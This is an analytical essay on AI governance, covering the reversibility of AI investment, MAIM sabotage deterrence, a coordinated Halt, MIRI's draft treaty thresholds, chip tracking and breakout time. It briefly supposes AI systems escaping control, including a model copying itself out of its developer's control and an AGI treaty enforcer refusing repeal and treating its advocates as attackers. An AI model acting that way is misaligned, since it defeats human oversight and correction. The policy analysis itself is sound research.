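A financial bust might slow AI development, which politicians have not managed to do. The four largest investors had a combined free cash flow (the money left after running costs and investment) of $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. If revenue is lower than expected, they will have to cut their spending or borrow more. A bust would affect many developers at once, so none would have to trust its rivals to slow down too. But developers with state support, in China or elsewhere, might carry on.

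This would be the kind of outside force that Unruh thought might be necessary, but it might not bring lasting restraint. A company can postpone next year's data centre more easily than cancel a contract it has already signed. Governments might rescue a failing company because they thought it vital to national security. Bankrupt firms' chips would also still work, and new owners might buy them cheaply.

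*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task would still fall at least fourfold a year even if investment in computing no longer grew as it has. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The estimate assumes that hardware and methods keep improving at roughly their recent pace, which a severe bust might prevent. If it is right, a bust could slow vertical proliferation a good deal while horizontal proliferation continued.

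Governments can respond to the same energy shock in opposite ways. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up prices, some prioritized clean energy and others expanded fossil fuel production, according to Meckling, Lipscy and colleagues in *Why nations lead or lag in energy transitions*. They conclude that a government can bring about change if its institutions either protect officials from the groups that stand to lose or help it compensate those groups. This makes an AI bust more useful to a government that already has a plan for restraint. Shareholders who had just lost most of their money would have less to defend and would cost less to compensate.

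### Which grade of reversibility?

On their own, the investments of 2026 are costly to reverse, the mildest of the three grades. The sums are very large, but governments could compensate investors for part of them, and most of the equipment will lose its value within about six years. Much of the equipment would also remain in profitable use if frontier training halted.

Together, investment, dependence and politics already seem to make rapid development mildly hysteretic, meaning that it would be hard to reverse even if its original causes weakened. If investors lost their enthusiasm tomorrow, the data centres, the lobby and the military programmes would remain, and no company or state could afford to buy out all the others. This judgement rests heavily on the comparison with energy, because no government has yet seriously tried to slow frontier development and met the full opposition of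 these groups. Hysteresis is likely to be strongest where customers can no longer work without AI, although there is least direct evidence about those cases.

The figures for spending, contracts and lobbying do not support a claim of irreversibility. Only the argument of Kulveit and colleagues points toward irreversibility, and it depends on AI replacing most of the work that gives people their influence.

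## Which arrangements could last

Rivalry, falling costs and investment keep AI development moving quickly, but they do not determine who will control it. Governments could take over the leading companies, sabotage each other's projects or agree to stop development. Any of these arrangements might last a long time or only be a step toward another.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four possibilities. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, and they think that superintelligence built in the near future would probably lead to human extinction. Their scenarios are:

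- Light-Touch, in which private companies develop AI and governments seldom intervene, much as today.
- US National Project, in which the American government directs a race to superintelligence and tries to keep the technology from everyone else.
- Threat of Sabotage, in which states hold back because rivals would attack any project that went too far.
- Off Switch and Halt, in which states build the means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide (the Off Switch) and later use them to impose a moratorium (the Halt).

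They rate each scenario for four dangers:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | high | high | mid | mid |
| US National Project | high | low | high | high |
| Threat of Sabotage | mid | low | high | mid |
| Off Switch and Halt | low | low | low | mid |

These are the judgements of two people who favour a Halt, and they concern how dangerous the arrangements are, not how long they would last. A safer arrangement can be less stable than a dangerous one.

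### Light-touch competition

Barnett and Scher call the present arrangement untenable. They have seen no credible account of how it could be stable in the long run, and they expect governments to intervene once AI becomes important enough to militaries and economies. A company probably cannot stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its model weights. A government that cares about its country's lead in AI may therefore begin by helping with security and later want a say in what the company builds. Its interest will grow if models can help design new weapons.

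This makes more government involvement very likely, but it doesn't show that companies will lose control. Barnett and Scher suggest that AI developers could become like defence contractors, which follow government security rules but otherwise largely run their own affairs. The companies' independence looks unstable, but the race may well continue even if governments take over, because rivalry between companies can become rivalry between states.

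AI will also stay dispersed after the light-touch period ends. Suppose the period lasts until 2029, when the US government takes charge of every American frontier developer. The government could classify their research and close their public services within days, but published weights, chips sold abroad and the knowledge of thousands of engineers would stay largely beyond its control. Barnett and Scher worry that the spread of chips and critical knowledge could make a long moratorium harder. Light-touch competition may end soon, but while it lasts, it makes any later arrangement to restrain AI less stable.

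Delaying restrictions until governments take control would therefore be a mistake. Governments may eventually do so, but by then they will have more holders to restrict.

### A US national project

Barnett and Scher compare a national AI project to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, each of which cost about half a per cent of American output in its peak years. The same share today would be roughly $150 billion, less than Amazon alone plans to invest in 2026. A national project on that scale could not outspend the private developers, so it would probably have to absorb them.

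The project would depend on its lead and its secrecy to last, and both are fragile. Barnett and Scher list seven ways it could fail: too small a lead, the spread of dangerous capabilities to terrorists or hostile states, war, technical limits, loss of control, failure to turn better AI into dominance, and bad government. If each had a 20 per cent chance, independently of the others, the project would succeed about one time in five. The 20 per cent figure is invented, and the failures would not really be independent, but a plan with seven ways to fail needs each of them to be very unlikely.

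If the project succeeded, the United States could shut down rival projects and force other countries into a system it led. This lock-in could last a very long time. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all others if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, because even a small lead could grow into a decisive one. Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence is a reason to doubt this outcome. If AGI cannot disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, the project cannot achieve its goal, and the United States would remain in an arms race that it had made worse.

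A national project might also turn into a Halt. One authority would control the frontier developers and could stop them all with a single decision, which is easier than persuading five companies to trust one another. But that authority would have to give up the advantage the project was meant to win. It might have little time to decide, because the project would give rivals a strong reason to attack.

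### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using that threat of attack to keep the peace. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first. As Katzke and Futerman also argue, a state about to lose the race has reason to attack the leader's project. If both sides know this, neither has much reason to start racing.

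Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of increasingly severe attacks. A state would start with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often. It would then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes, then wider hostilities. They think the AI powers are already vulnerable to such attacks, because large data centres above ground cannot survive hypersonic missiles, and burying one would make construction take three to five times as long.

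For the standoff to hold, Barnett and Scher say, states need to see each other's progress and be able to disrupt it, and they must do both faster than a rival can gain a decisive advantage. This means that

time to notice + time to decide and strike < breakout time,

where breakout time is how long a state needs to get past the forbidden level once it decides to try. If spies need two months to notice a forbidden project and their government needs another month to act, they can stop a project that takes a year, but not one that takes three weeks.

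Much therefore depends on which activity triggers an attack. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as the trigger, with thousands of AI systems designing their successors. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about the last point at which a state could react, since research might then move too fast for anyone to respond. Companies would also approach the line gradually, automating a little more of their research with each model, so it may never be clear when they cross it. Foreign spies would have to judge capabilities that even the developers have trouble predicting.

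Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair answer to the demand for precision, but a state still has to know roughly what its rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could demand them under threat of sabotage. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would need the information from inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

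Security is a further difficulty. Barnett and Scher point out that AI projects would need to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but weakly enough protected that a rival government could spy on and sabotage them. Few projects could deliberately keep their security at that level.

### Does sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to the last good copy after an attack. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two war games about AI, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other, and both kept going at a slower pace.

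If a rival's attacks set a two-year project back by two months every six months, the project makes four months of progress in that time and finishes after about three years. The rival could stop the project only if each attack undid all the progress made since the last one. The delays will probably shrink as the defenders repair the weaknesses that the attacker has used.

The threat of delay may not deter a state that values superintelligence highly enough. If a state thinks superintelligence is worth ten times the project's cost and weighs only the expected gain, it will go ahead unless it thinks sabotage is more than 90 per cent likely to make the project fail. A cautious government might give up at a lower risk of failure, but one that expects its rival to win otherwise might accept a higher risk. MIRI concludes that the attacker would probably have to threaten things other than AI projects,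 which makes war more likely.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argues more broadly that MAIM lacks what made nuclear deterrence effective, including clear red lines and a reliable ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. In their account, a state sabotages a project because the project threatens it, and the sabotage can work even if nobody proves who did it. They also argue that sabotage is useful even when it doesn't stop a determined rival, because the rival has to spend money on protection, which reveals its intentions.

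MAIM could be useful without being perfect, but that is a weaker claim than stability. If both sides lost two months out of six, the race would slow down but continue. *Superintelligence Strategy* says the standoff is not meant to last for decades, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope that it will hold for some years, until states can check one another's compliance. MIRI would rather draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. With inspections and limits on hardware, the standoff would look a lot like an Off Switch. MAIM's supporters and critics therefore agree that it should turn into something else, but they disagree about whether it would last long enough to do so.

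MAIM also depends on non-proliferation. It works best while dangerous training requires thousands of chips in a few places. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends keeping destabilising capabilities away from extremists, whom no threat would deter. If twenty groups could do the training on scattered hardware, there would be too many sites to watch, and few of them would be worth bombing. MAIM would not prevent every disaster even between two states, since Barnett and Scher warn that the United States and China might come to trust each other and still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons.

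### A world of widespread AI and strong defences

Some people would accept that AI will spread and try to make the result safe. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for this approach in 2023, and people now call it defensive acceleration. Barnett and Scher describe it as investing heavily in technologies that protect people, so that nobody has to disarm rivals or stop them from building powerful AI. If it worked, it could be the most durable arrangement, because it would still hold when another actor acquired AI, and governments would not have to restrict access to models. Barnett and Scher also report the argument that many AI projects might spread power more evenly than one national project would. They doubt this, because a few companies could still become enormously rich and one of them could still seize power.

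Their main objection is that some weapons favour the attacker. A pathogen copies itself while a vaccine is still being developed and distributed. Threats of punishment do not deter a suicidal terrorist, so defences would have to stop the attack itself, for every weapon of mass destruction that AI makes available. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes a similar point about hacking. A frequently updated web browser can be fairly safe, but a water plant may run old software for years because it can't shut down for repairs or because the supplier has gone out of business.

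Defences must be better if more groups can attack. Suppose that 10,000 groups can use AI to make a pandemic weapon, that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying in any year, and that defences stop 90 per cent of attempts. The chance of at least one successful attack within 50 years is about 39 per cent. If defences stop 99 per cent, it falls to about 5 per cent. Keeping the weaker defences but limiting the capability to 1,000 groups has the same effect. In this example, a society could restrict access instead of improving defences, or do some of each.

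Defensive acceleration may still need some restrictions on technology. *Superintelligence Strategy* would let technologies that favour defenders spread freely and limit those that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher think that strict control of the supplies for dangerous technologies would improve Buterin's strategy, but would need much more government involvement. They also raise the possibility of surveillance by AI monitors that wipe their memories to protect people's privacy. Such additions make the strategy more plausible, but they require the state to take an active role.

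MacAskill raises a different problem, which would arise if defence worked too well. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways around them, but advanced technology might make the defenders' advantage permanent. Nobody could then conquer anybody else, and whoever held territory and resources at the start could keep them indefinitely. That could prevent many wars, but it would also protect a tyrant from outside intervention.

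### Does non-proliferation hold itself in place?

A Halt would need constant work to maintain. The compute needed for a given capability falls while existing chips keep working, so a limit that is safe in one year may be too loose a few years later. If dangerous training takes 100,000 chips today and the requirement falls threefold a year, it will take fewer than two chips of the same kind in ten years. A Halt would probably slow this decline, and Barnett and Scher add that new ideas may become harder to find. But even if the requirement fell only 1.5-fold a year, about 1,700 chips would be enough after ten years.

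Political changes could also end a Halt. Barnett and Scher say it would have to survive changes of government better than the nuclear agreement with Iran, which the United States left in 2018 under a new president. They think the research needed for safe superintelligence could take decades, and an agreement with a 5 per cent chance of collapse each year has only a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. A failed Halt would be hard to restart from the same point, because any dangerous model published in the meantime would stay in circulation.

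*Superintelligence Strategy* doubts that a moratorium would even get this far. Armed forces want many of the capabilities it would forbid, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. This criticism applies mainly to a voluntary pause, whereas Barnett and Scher want the ability to monitor and enforce a Halt to come first. But a Halt might also depend on threats. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in 2023 that signatories to a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The low rating for war in Barnett and Scher's table therefore seems to assume that almost everyone would comply.

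A Halt could become easier to sustain politically once it had begun. Every year of compliance would strengthen each state's trust in its rival, and companies would have less money tied up in a return to racing. But the Halt would also become harder to enforce technically, and it is unclear which change would be faster. The political gains alone seem unlikely to be enough, so someone would have to keep tightening the limits and looking for hidden projects for as long as the Halt lasted.

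### Could restraint entrench the wrong people?

A durable system of control might protect those who were ahead when it began. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that ordinary arms control is badly suited to AI, because military and civilian systems are often the same and inspectors would need access to both military and civilian secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on standards to make military systems recognisable, such as watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from profitable markets.

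Those incentives might hold the cartel together without much policing, an advantage few other proposals have. But a critic of concentrated power would fear the same incentives. Companies that set the conditions for entering a market have an interest in making them hard for newcomers to meet, and could present any loosening as a danger to the public.

Control of compute also gives governments power over their own citizens. A body that can find and shut down every large data centre could use that power to protect the public from a reckless developer, or to cut off a newspaper that had criticised a president. Barnett and Scher say that centralised control of compute carries a major risk of authoritarian rule. They rate the risk of a bad lock-in as "mid" for both a Halt and light-touch competition, so even by their own ratings a Halt would not lower that risk.

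MacAskill explains how temporary powers could become permanent. Leaders who are secure for 10 years may use that time to arrange another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government that took emergency control of AI chips could extend its power this way, particularly if it denied advanced AI to everyone else.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

AGI could make a treaty far more durable than any in history. In their paper for Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by AGI systems could pursue a fixed goal, such as a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, for millions of years. MacAskill describes how this might work. The makers of a constitution would train an AGI to understand and enforce it, and give the AGI power over police and military machines. They would keep copies of the AGI in many places so that no single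 accident could destroy it. From time to time they would start up the original version to check that later ones had not drifted from their purpose.

Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's police and military systems were loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks such treaties could benefit both countries by preventing wars, and he does not assume they would have to last forever.

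Permanence is dangerous because the reasons for a rule can disappear. Suppose governments ban a line of AI research in 2040 because nobody knows how to make its products safe. By 2100 scientists have solved the problem, and the research could cure diseases. People running an ordinary treaty could debate the ban and lift it. An AGI that enforces the treaty's original wording might refuse to lift it, and might treat a campaign for repeal as an attack on the treaty. Finnveden and his co-authors mention an extreme version, in which a very conservative institution halts progress in philosophy, and perhaps in technology and society, to keep its values from drifting.

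They do not think stability is always bad, since people who want liberal democracy to survive may need some of it. Extreme stability of this kind depends on reliably giving an AGI the intended goals, which nobody can yet do. A Halt that began soon would prevent the development of the systems needed to make it last forever. People would have to run it, and they can change their minds. This protects a Halt against one kind of lock-in but also makes it more likely to fail.

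### MIRI's case for shared control

Barnett and Scher respond to the fear of authoritarian control by first distinguishing an Off Switch from a Halt. An Off Switch is the means to stop dangerous AI, which countries could build without yet agreeing to use it. A Halt would be meant to last only until there was justified confidence that development could continue without catastrophe. Safe, narrow uses, in medicine for example, would continue during a Halt, and monitoring could use methods that reveal as little as possible about a data centre's other work.

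They also want several countries to control enforcement together, so that none could turn the system against the others. They contrast this with a national project, in which the United States might share the benefits of AI to placate everyone else. Under a Halt, countries would share the benefits as "more equal participants". If American and Chinese laboratories also faced the same limits and inspections, each government would have a selfish reason to keep the inspectors' powers narrow, because those powers would apply to it too.

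This is a good answer to the fear that one country would dominate, but a weaker answer to the other fears. Even if the rules are equal, a freeze can keep the country with the most chips and the best models ahead. Governments that watch one another may still help one another control their citizens. Someone also has to decide when confidence is justified. Those who benefit from the freeze could always ask for more evidence, so the agreement would need a way to end that did not depend on them alone, such as expiring on a fixed date unless members renewed it. But each renewal date would also give opponents a chance to let the Halt lapse.

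Racing also risks locking in a concentration of power. Barnett and Scher rate a national project as the worst of their four scenarios for lock-in, and unrestrained competition could end with one winner. Anyone who opposes restraint because it concentrates power therefore has to show that power would be less concentrated without it.

The table compares the arrangements on durability. A treaty enforced by AGI could come out of several of them.

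| Arrangement | What sustains it | What undermines it | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-touch competition | Commercial rivalry, investment and governments' reluctance to intervene | AI's growing military importance, theft of weights, a serious accident | Governments can end it at a cost, but published weights and know-how remain |
| US national project | A long lead, secrecy and fear of rivals | Sabotage, theft, loss of control, a lead too small to give dominance | Costly to reverse during the race, and perhaps irreversible if the project wins |
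| Mutual threat of sabotage | Visible and vulnerable data centres, slow breakout | Scattered or hidden training, better security, more holders | Easy to leave, but hard to restore once a state has broken out |
| Coordinated Halt | Verification, shared fear and expectations of compliance | Falling compute needs, changes of government, secret projects | States can lift it, but a lapse may do permanent damage |
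| Widespread AI with strong defences | Defences that keep up with attacks, control of dangerous materials | A weapon that strongly favours attackers | The spread is largely irreversible, and the defences need constant renewal |
| Treaty enforced by AGI | Loyal enforcement systems with many copies and military control | Faulty goals, or an outside power strong enough to defeat it | Nearly irreversible unless its makers build in a way to change it |

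## What a slowdown would require, now and later

An early slowdown requires few people to agree. If one company is far ahead of its rivals, its government can order a pause and check compliance with a handful of inspectors. As AI spreads, more parties have to agree, inspectors have more to watch, and governments can undo less of what has already happened.

| Situation | Who must agree | What inspectors must monitor | What nobody can undo |
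|---|---|---|---|
| A few developers, one of them clearly ahead | The leader's government | A few large data centres and the leader's research | Published methods and what engineers have learned |
| Several developers in two states | Both governments, and before long any other state whose companies could catch up | Chips, data centres and research in both states, and chip sales to everyone else | Each state's expertise and any copies of stolen weights |
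| Capable open-weight models in circulation | Every state with enough chips to improve those models | All of this, plus further training and large-scale use of published models | Public access to the models |
| AI that can do AI research on little compute | Nearly every state, and in effect anyone with suitable hardware | Small clusters of chips, perhaps home computers, and research itself | The spread of such systems and of the methods they have found |

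These situations overlap. In October 2026, developers in both the United States and China are near the frontier, capable open-weight models are in circulation, and developers already use the newest closed models to help build their successors.

The requirements for a slowdown change most once a finished model is itself dangerous, because a slowdown then has to control what people do with models they already have, as well as stop new training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, gives this as a reason not to wait. It concentrates on training because controls on running models would be more invasive.

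### The Off Switch and the Halt

MIRI's Off Switch is mostly preparation. Barnett and Scher want some legitimate authority, such as the US government, the UN Security Council or a group of states, to have the equipment, legal powers and staff to stop dangerous AI everywhere, for decades if necessary. The switch could have several settings. One might stop only the largest training runs, and another might also stop companies from running certain models. The simplest version would work only inside the United States, but even that needs preparation, because it is unclear whether a president could legally halt AI tomorrow.

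A Halt could have three phases. Governments would first deal with any emergency, such as an AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's control. A pause of months or years would then give them time to set up inspections and negotiate, and a long moratorium would follow. Governments could skip the first phase by halting before an emergency happened, which MIRI would prefer.

Whoever controls the switch has to rely on a forecast, because pressing it after a dangerous system has escaped may achieve nothing, but pressing it on a false alarm could be very expensive.

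### How much proliferation is too much?

Barnett and Scher ask what level of AI proliferation would make an Off Switch infeasible, but they leave the question open. They suggest that a model might be too dangerous to spread if it speeds up AI research fivefold, reaches "Critical" (the highest danger level in OpenAI's safety policy), or would make an Off Switch infeasible if somebody published it. The last test is the right one, but nobody could apply it without first knowing what makes an Off Switch infeasible.

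An Off Switch faces roughly the same test as mutual sabotage, in that governments must be able to detect and stop a violation within the breakout time. The relevant breakout time is that of the best-placed group hidden from inspectors, using the best model, methods and chips it can get. Stronger published models, better published methods and more hidden chips all shorten it, so no particular number of holders marks the limit. For example, a thousand groups with a weak model and a few chips each may be less of a problem than one secret state project.

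The limit also depends on the danger. If a published model can already guide a novice through making a pathogen, an Off Switch comes too late to prevent that, even if nobody trains a successor. The same switch might still prevent a superintelligence that takes 100,000 chips to build. An Off Switch therefore stops being useful against different dangers at different times. Governments can no longer withdraw the open-weight models of 2026, but they could still stop the largest training runs, because those need huge numbers of chips. It is much less certain what they could do about smaller groups that improve published models, and most of the disagreement about whether it is "too late" should be about that.

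### Breakout time when AI does the research

The nuclear agreement with Iran was meant to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay on LessWrong, proposes a similar rule for AI. Governments would limit development to a level from which even a skilled and well-funded cheat would need two or three years to reach a dangerous one. The margin is wide because a cheat expected to need three years might need only one.

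Such estimates are harder for AI than for uranium. Enriching the second half of the uranium for a bomb takes as much work as enriching the first half, but each better AI model speeds up work on the next. The last fifth of the progress toward a dangerous system may therefore take less time than the fifth before it.

Suppose a cheat starting from the permitted models and chips would need four years of ordinary research to build a dangerous system. If AI assistance doubles the speed of research, this breakout time falls to two years. A fivefold speed-up cuts it to under ten months, and a tenfold speed-up to under five. If governments need a year to detect and stop the project, they can tolerate at most a fourfold speed-up, so with these invented figures MIRI's suggested fivefold test would come slightly too late. Real research also has to wait for experiments, so a tight limit on chips would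 slow even a brilliant automated researcher.

Once a model speeds up research too much, banning its successor is no longer enough. Governments would also have to keep people from using the existing model for research, or have it deleted. The essay recommends destroying at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, although it calls this a gut instinct. MIRI's draft treaty, written a year earlier, would have let people keep using every model that already existed. If the essay is right, the delay has added a new requirement. This is another example of hysteresis, because a ban on further training would have prevented the problem but can no longer remove it.

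Nobody knows how to verify that every copy of a model has been deleted. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could watch a company wipe its servers, but they could not prove that no employee or spy had kept a copy.

Deletion would also set AI capabilities back at most to the level of the best published model. The essay puts that model six to eight months behind the closed frontier, while Epoch AI's estimate was four months. Destroying the leading models would therefore delay a cheater by months, and by fewer if progress was fast. Reducing the number of chips that any group may hold would probably do more, because anyone with a hidden copy would still need hardware for large-scale research.

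### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, in which a small executive council would initially make the main decisions. Their draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run, and sets limits on chips relative to the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
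| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Holding chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s | Only in monitored facilities |

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same figures, which are strict. A training run at its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about a million dollars, and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes looser proposals. One would ban training only above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 25 times MIRI's limit, and another would reserve all training above 10²⁴ FLOP for a multinational institution.

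MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains its choice of threshold. Ideally a treaty would limit what models can do, but nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, whereas a developer can calculate the number of operations in advance. Nobody knows how many operations superintelligence would take either. MIRI admits that it would be gambling that superintelligence would take more than 10²⁴ operations, and it prefers to gamble on a low number.

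These limits would become less effective as compute needs fell. Sixteen H100s would take about 730 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, long enough for somebody to notice. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then after one year the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 243 days, and after three years in 27 days. To preserve the two-year wait, governments would have to cut the limit to five chips after one year and to less than one chip after three.

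Delay before the treaty starts has the same effect. To be as strict as a limit of 10²⁴ is today, a limit set two years from now would have to be about 10²³, or about 3 × 10²² if methods improved sixfold a year. A lower limit catches more ordinary users. MIRI concedes that even now inspectors probably can't reliably find clusters of 16 chips.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes training more efficient. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

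Controlling research is the hardest part of the treaty to defend. People can develop ideas without a data centre, and a government that decides what scientists may study can easily go too far. In the LessWrong discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence, one participant wanted to restrict the publication of new methods. Another replied that this would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. But without some control of research, methods would eventually improve so much that the chip limit would have to cover home computers, and monitoring those would be worse than controlling research. Governments could avoid both only if the Halt ended before methods had improved that much.

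### Finding and watching the chips

Compute is still the best means of enforcing a slowdown. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes how governments can control where chips go or change chip designs to help with monitoring.

Limiting the supply of new chips is the easier part of a slowdown. *AI breakout time* points out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. It produces about 60 a year, at $200–400 million each, and depends on a single German supplier, Carl Zeiss, for the optics. A government that controlled these two companies could stop the expansion of advanced chip-making almost at once, though existing factories could keep running. This bottleneck may not last, since other countries could eventually build their own supply chains.

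The chips already in use are harder to control. If all chips lasted six years, as Alphabet assumes for its servers, and sales had been constant, half would still be in service three years after production stopped. But if sales had been growing by 84 per cent a year, like recent spending by the largest investors, 86 per cent would remain after three years and 47 per cent after five. Newer chips are also more powerful, so an even larger share of the computing power would remain. A ban on new chips would therefore take longer to have much effect if it followed a boom.

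Scher and colleagues would require governments to locate existing chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections. They argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which the United States and China would track 98.5 per cent of chips. If the world had 20 million H100-class chips, the untracked 1.5 per cent would be 300,000. Working together perfectly, those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about an hour. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges great uncertainty about covert projects.

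A chip could report its location using a secret key built into it, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the report. Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing, and similar devices might one day distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. The AI Futures Project's plan allows one to two years to develop verification that neither side has to take on trust.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that a slowdown does not have to wait for this. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's AI companies, question staff, and read the logs, code and messages that the companies already keep. To find hidden projects, they would compare chip makers' sales records with the chips they had seen. The inspectors would learn trade secrets, but the paper argues that spies can already steal most of these.

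That answer is persuasive for commercial laboratories and removes one excuse for delay, but it is much less persuasive for military ones. A government that suspects its rival of stealing secrets does not usually admit that rival's inspectors, and AI is moving into classified work. Inspections would therefore be easier to arrange before armed forces run their own frontier projects.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes the broader criticism that monitoring can reveal that a state has broken a rule, but cannot give it a reason to keep following the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. This is true, so verification cannot replace the incentives that rivalry creates. But verification may be what states in a trust dilemma lack.

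Some people would go further and scrap the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure for superintelligence. They prefer to keep existing chips so that people can go on using today's models, even though this shortens the breakout time. Scrapping chips would also make a hidden stock more valuable, because nobody else would have one.

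### A domestic halt first?

Because negotiations take time, Barnett and Scher consider having the United States first halt development at home, then use its lead to negotiate an international agreement. Halting would also be a sacrifice, and therefore a believable sign that the United States took the danger seriously. They don't think a halt in one country could last.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pact between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. Six months is shorter than the one to two years that the AI Futures Project allows for developing verification, so halting first and then developing verification would probably fail unless much of that work was already done or human inspectors could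 start without it.

Critics object that rivals would use a slowdown to gain ground. According to Fortune (2026), people have long believed that a pause would give China an advantage. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a US slowdown would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. *America First* argues that the United States needs a deal with China only if China could otherwise overtake it, and asks whether the United States could set the pace alone.

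This reply is more convincing about whether China would overtake the United States than about whether it would catch up. Chinese developers could still learn from the American models that existed when the halt began, so they might close the gap almost as fast as before. They would slow down only when they had nobody left to copy. If the American lead were a year or two, a domestic halt would be a sensible first step. If the lead were a few months, Barnett and Scher think the two countries would probably have to stop together. The American government could still prepare for its own halt in advance and offer to start on the day that China did.

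### Would progress jump after a pause?

Another objection is that developers could make a sudden leap when a pause ends, if chips and methods keep improving while large training runs are illegal. The gap between what they are allowed to train and what they could train is called an overhang. Critics fear that a leap would be more dangerous than steady progress because society would have less time to notice problems and respond.

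In a hypothetical example, a ban on large training runs lasts five years. Chip factories keep working, so the world's computing power doubles every year, and training methods become three times as efficient each year. When the ban ends, developers could train with the equivalent of about 7,800 times as much compute as when it began. If governments had also frozen the stock of chips and slowed the efficiency gains to 1.5-fold a year, the increase would be about 7.6-fold.

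The size of an overhang therefore depends heavily on what the pause covers. Progress in methods would probably slow somewhat even without a research ban, because developers test many methods in large experiments. A participant in the discussion of AI 2040 guessed that about 90 per cent of this progress depends on scale.

Governments could also raise the limit gradually. If they allowed a threefold increase every six months, they would work through a 7.6-fold overhang in about a year and a 7,800-fold overhang in about four years. They would need to agree on how to end the restrictions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends founding a new organisation at the start of a fixed period of restraint. When the period ended, the organisation would specify the conditions for safe development. It would have time to learn before deciding, but states would be agreeing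 to rules they had not yet seen.

A gradual exit does not help if the agreement collapses, because everyone would then race with whatever chips and methods had accumulated, perhaps with less trust than before. The overhang objection is therefore a good argument against a pause on training alone, especially a voluntary one, but a weaker argument against a Halt that also restricts chips and research.

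Even a Halt requires choosing what to restrain most. AI 2040 lets computing power grow under supervision while holding back better methods, so a leaked discovery could have a sudden and very large effect. One participant in the discussion preferred to restrict chips heavily and let methods improve slowly, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. A leak would then do less damage at first, but each improvement in methods would bring dangerous training closer to being possible on small clusters that inspectors cannot find.

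### Decide now, or build the capacity first?

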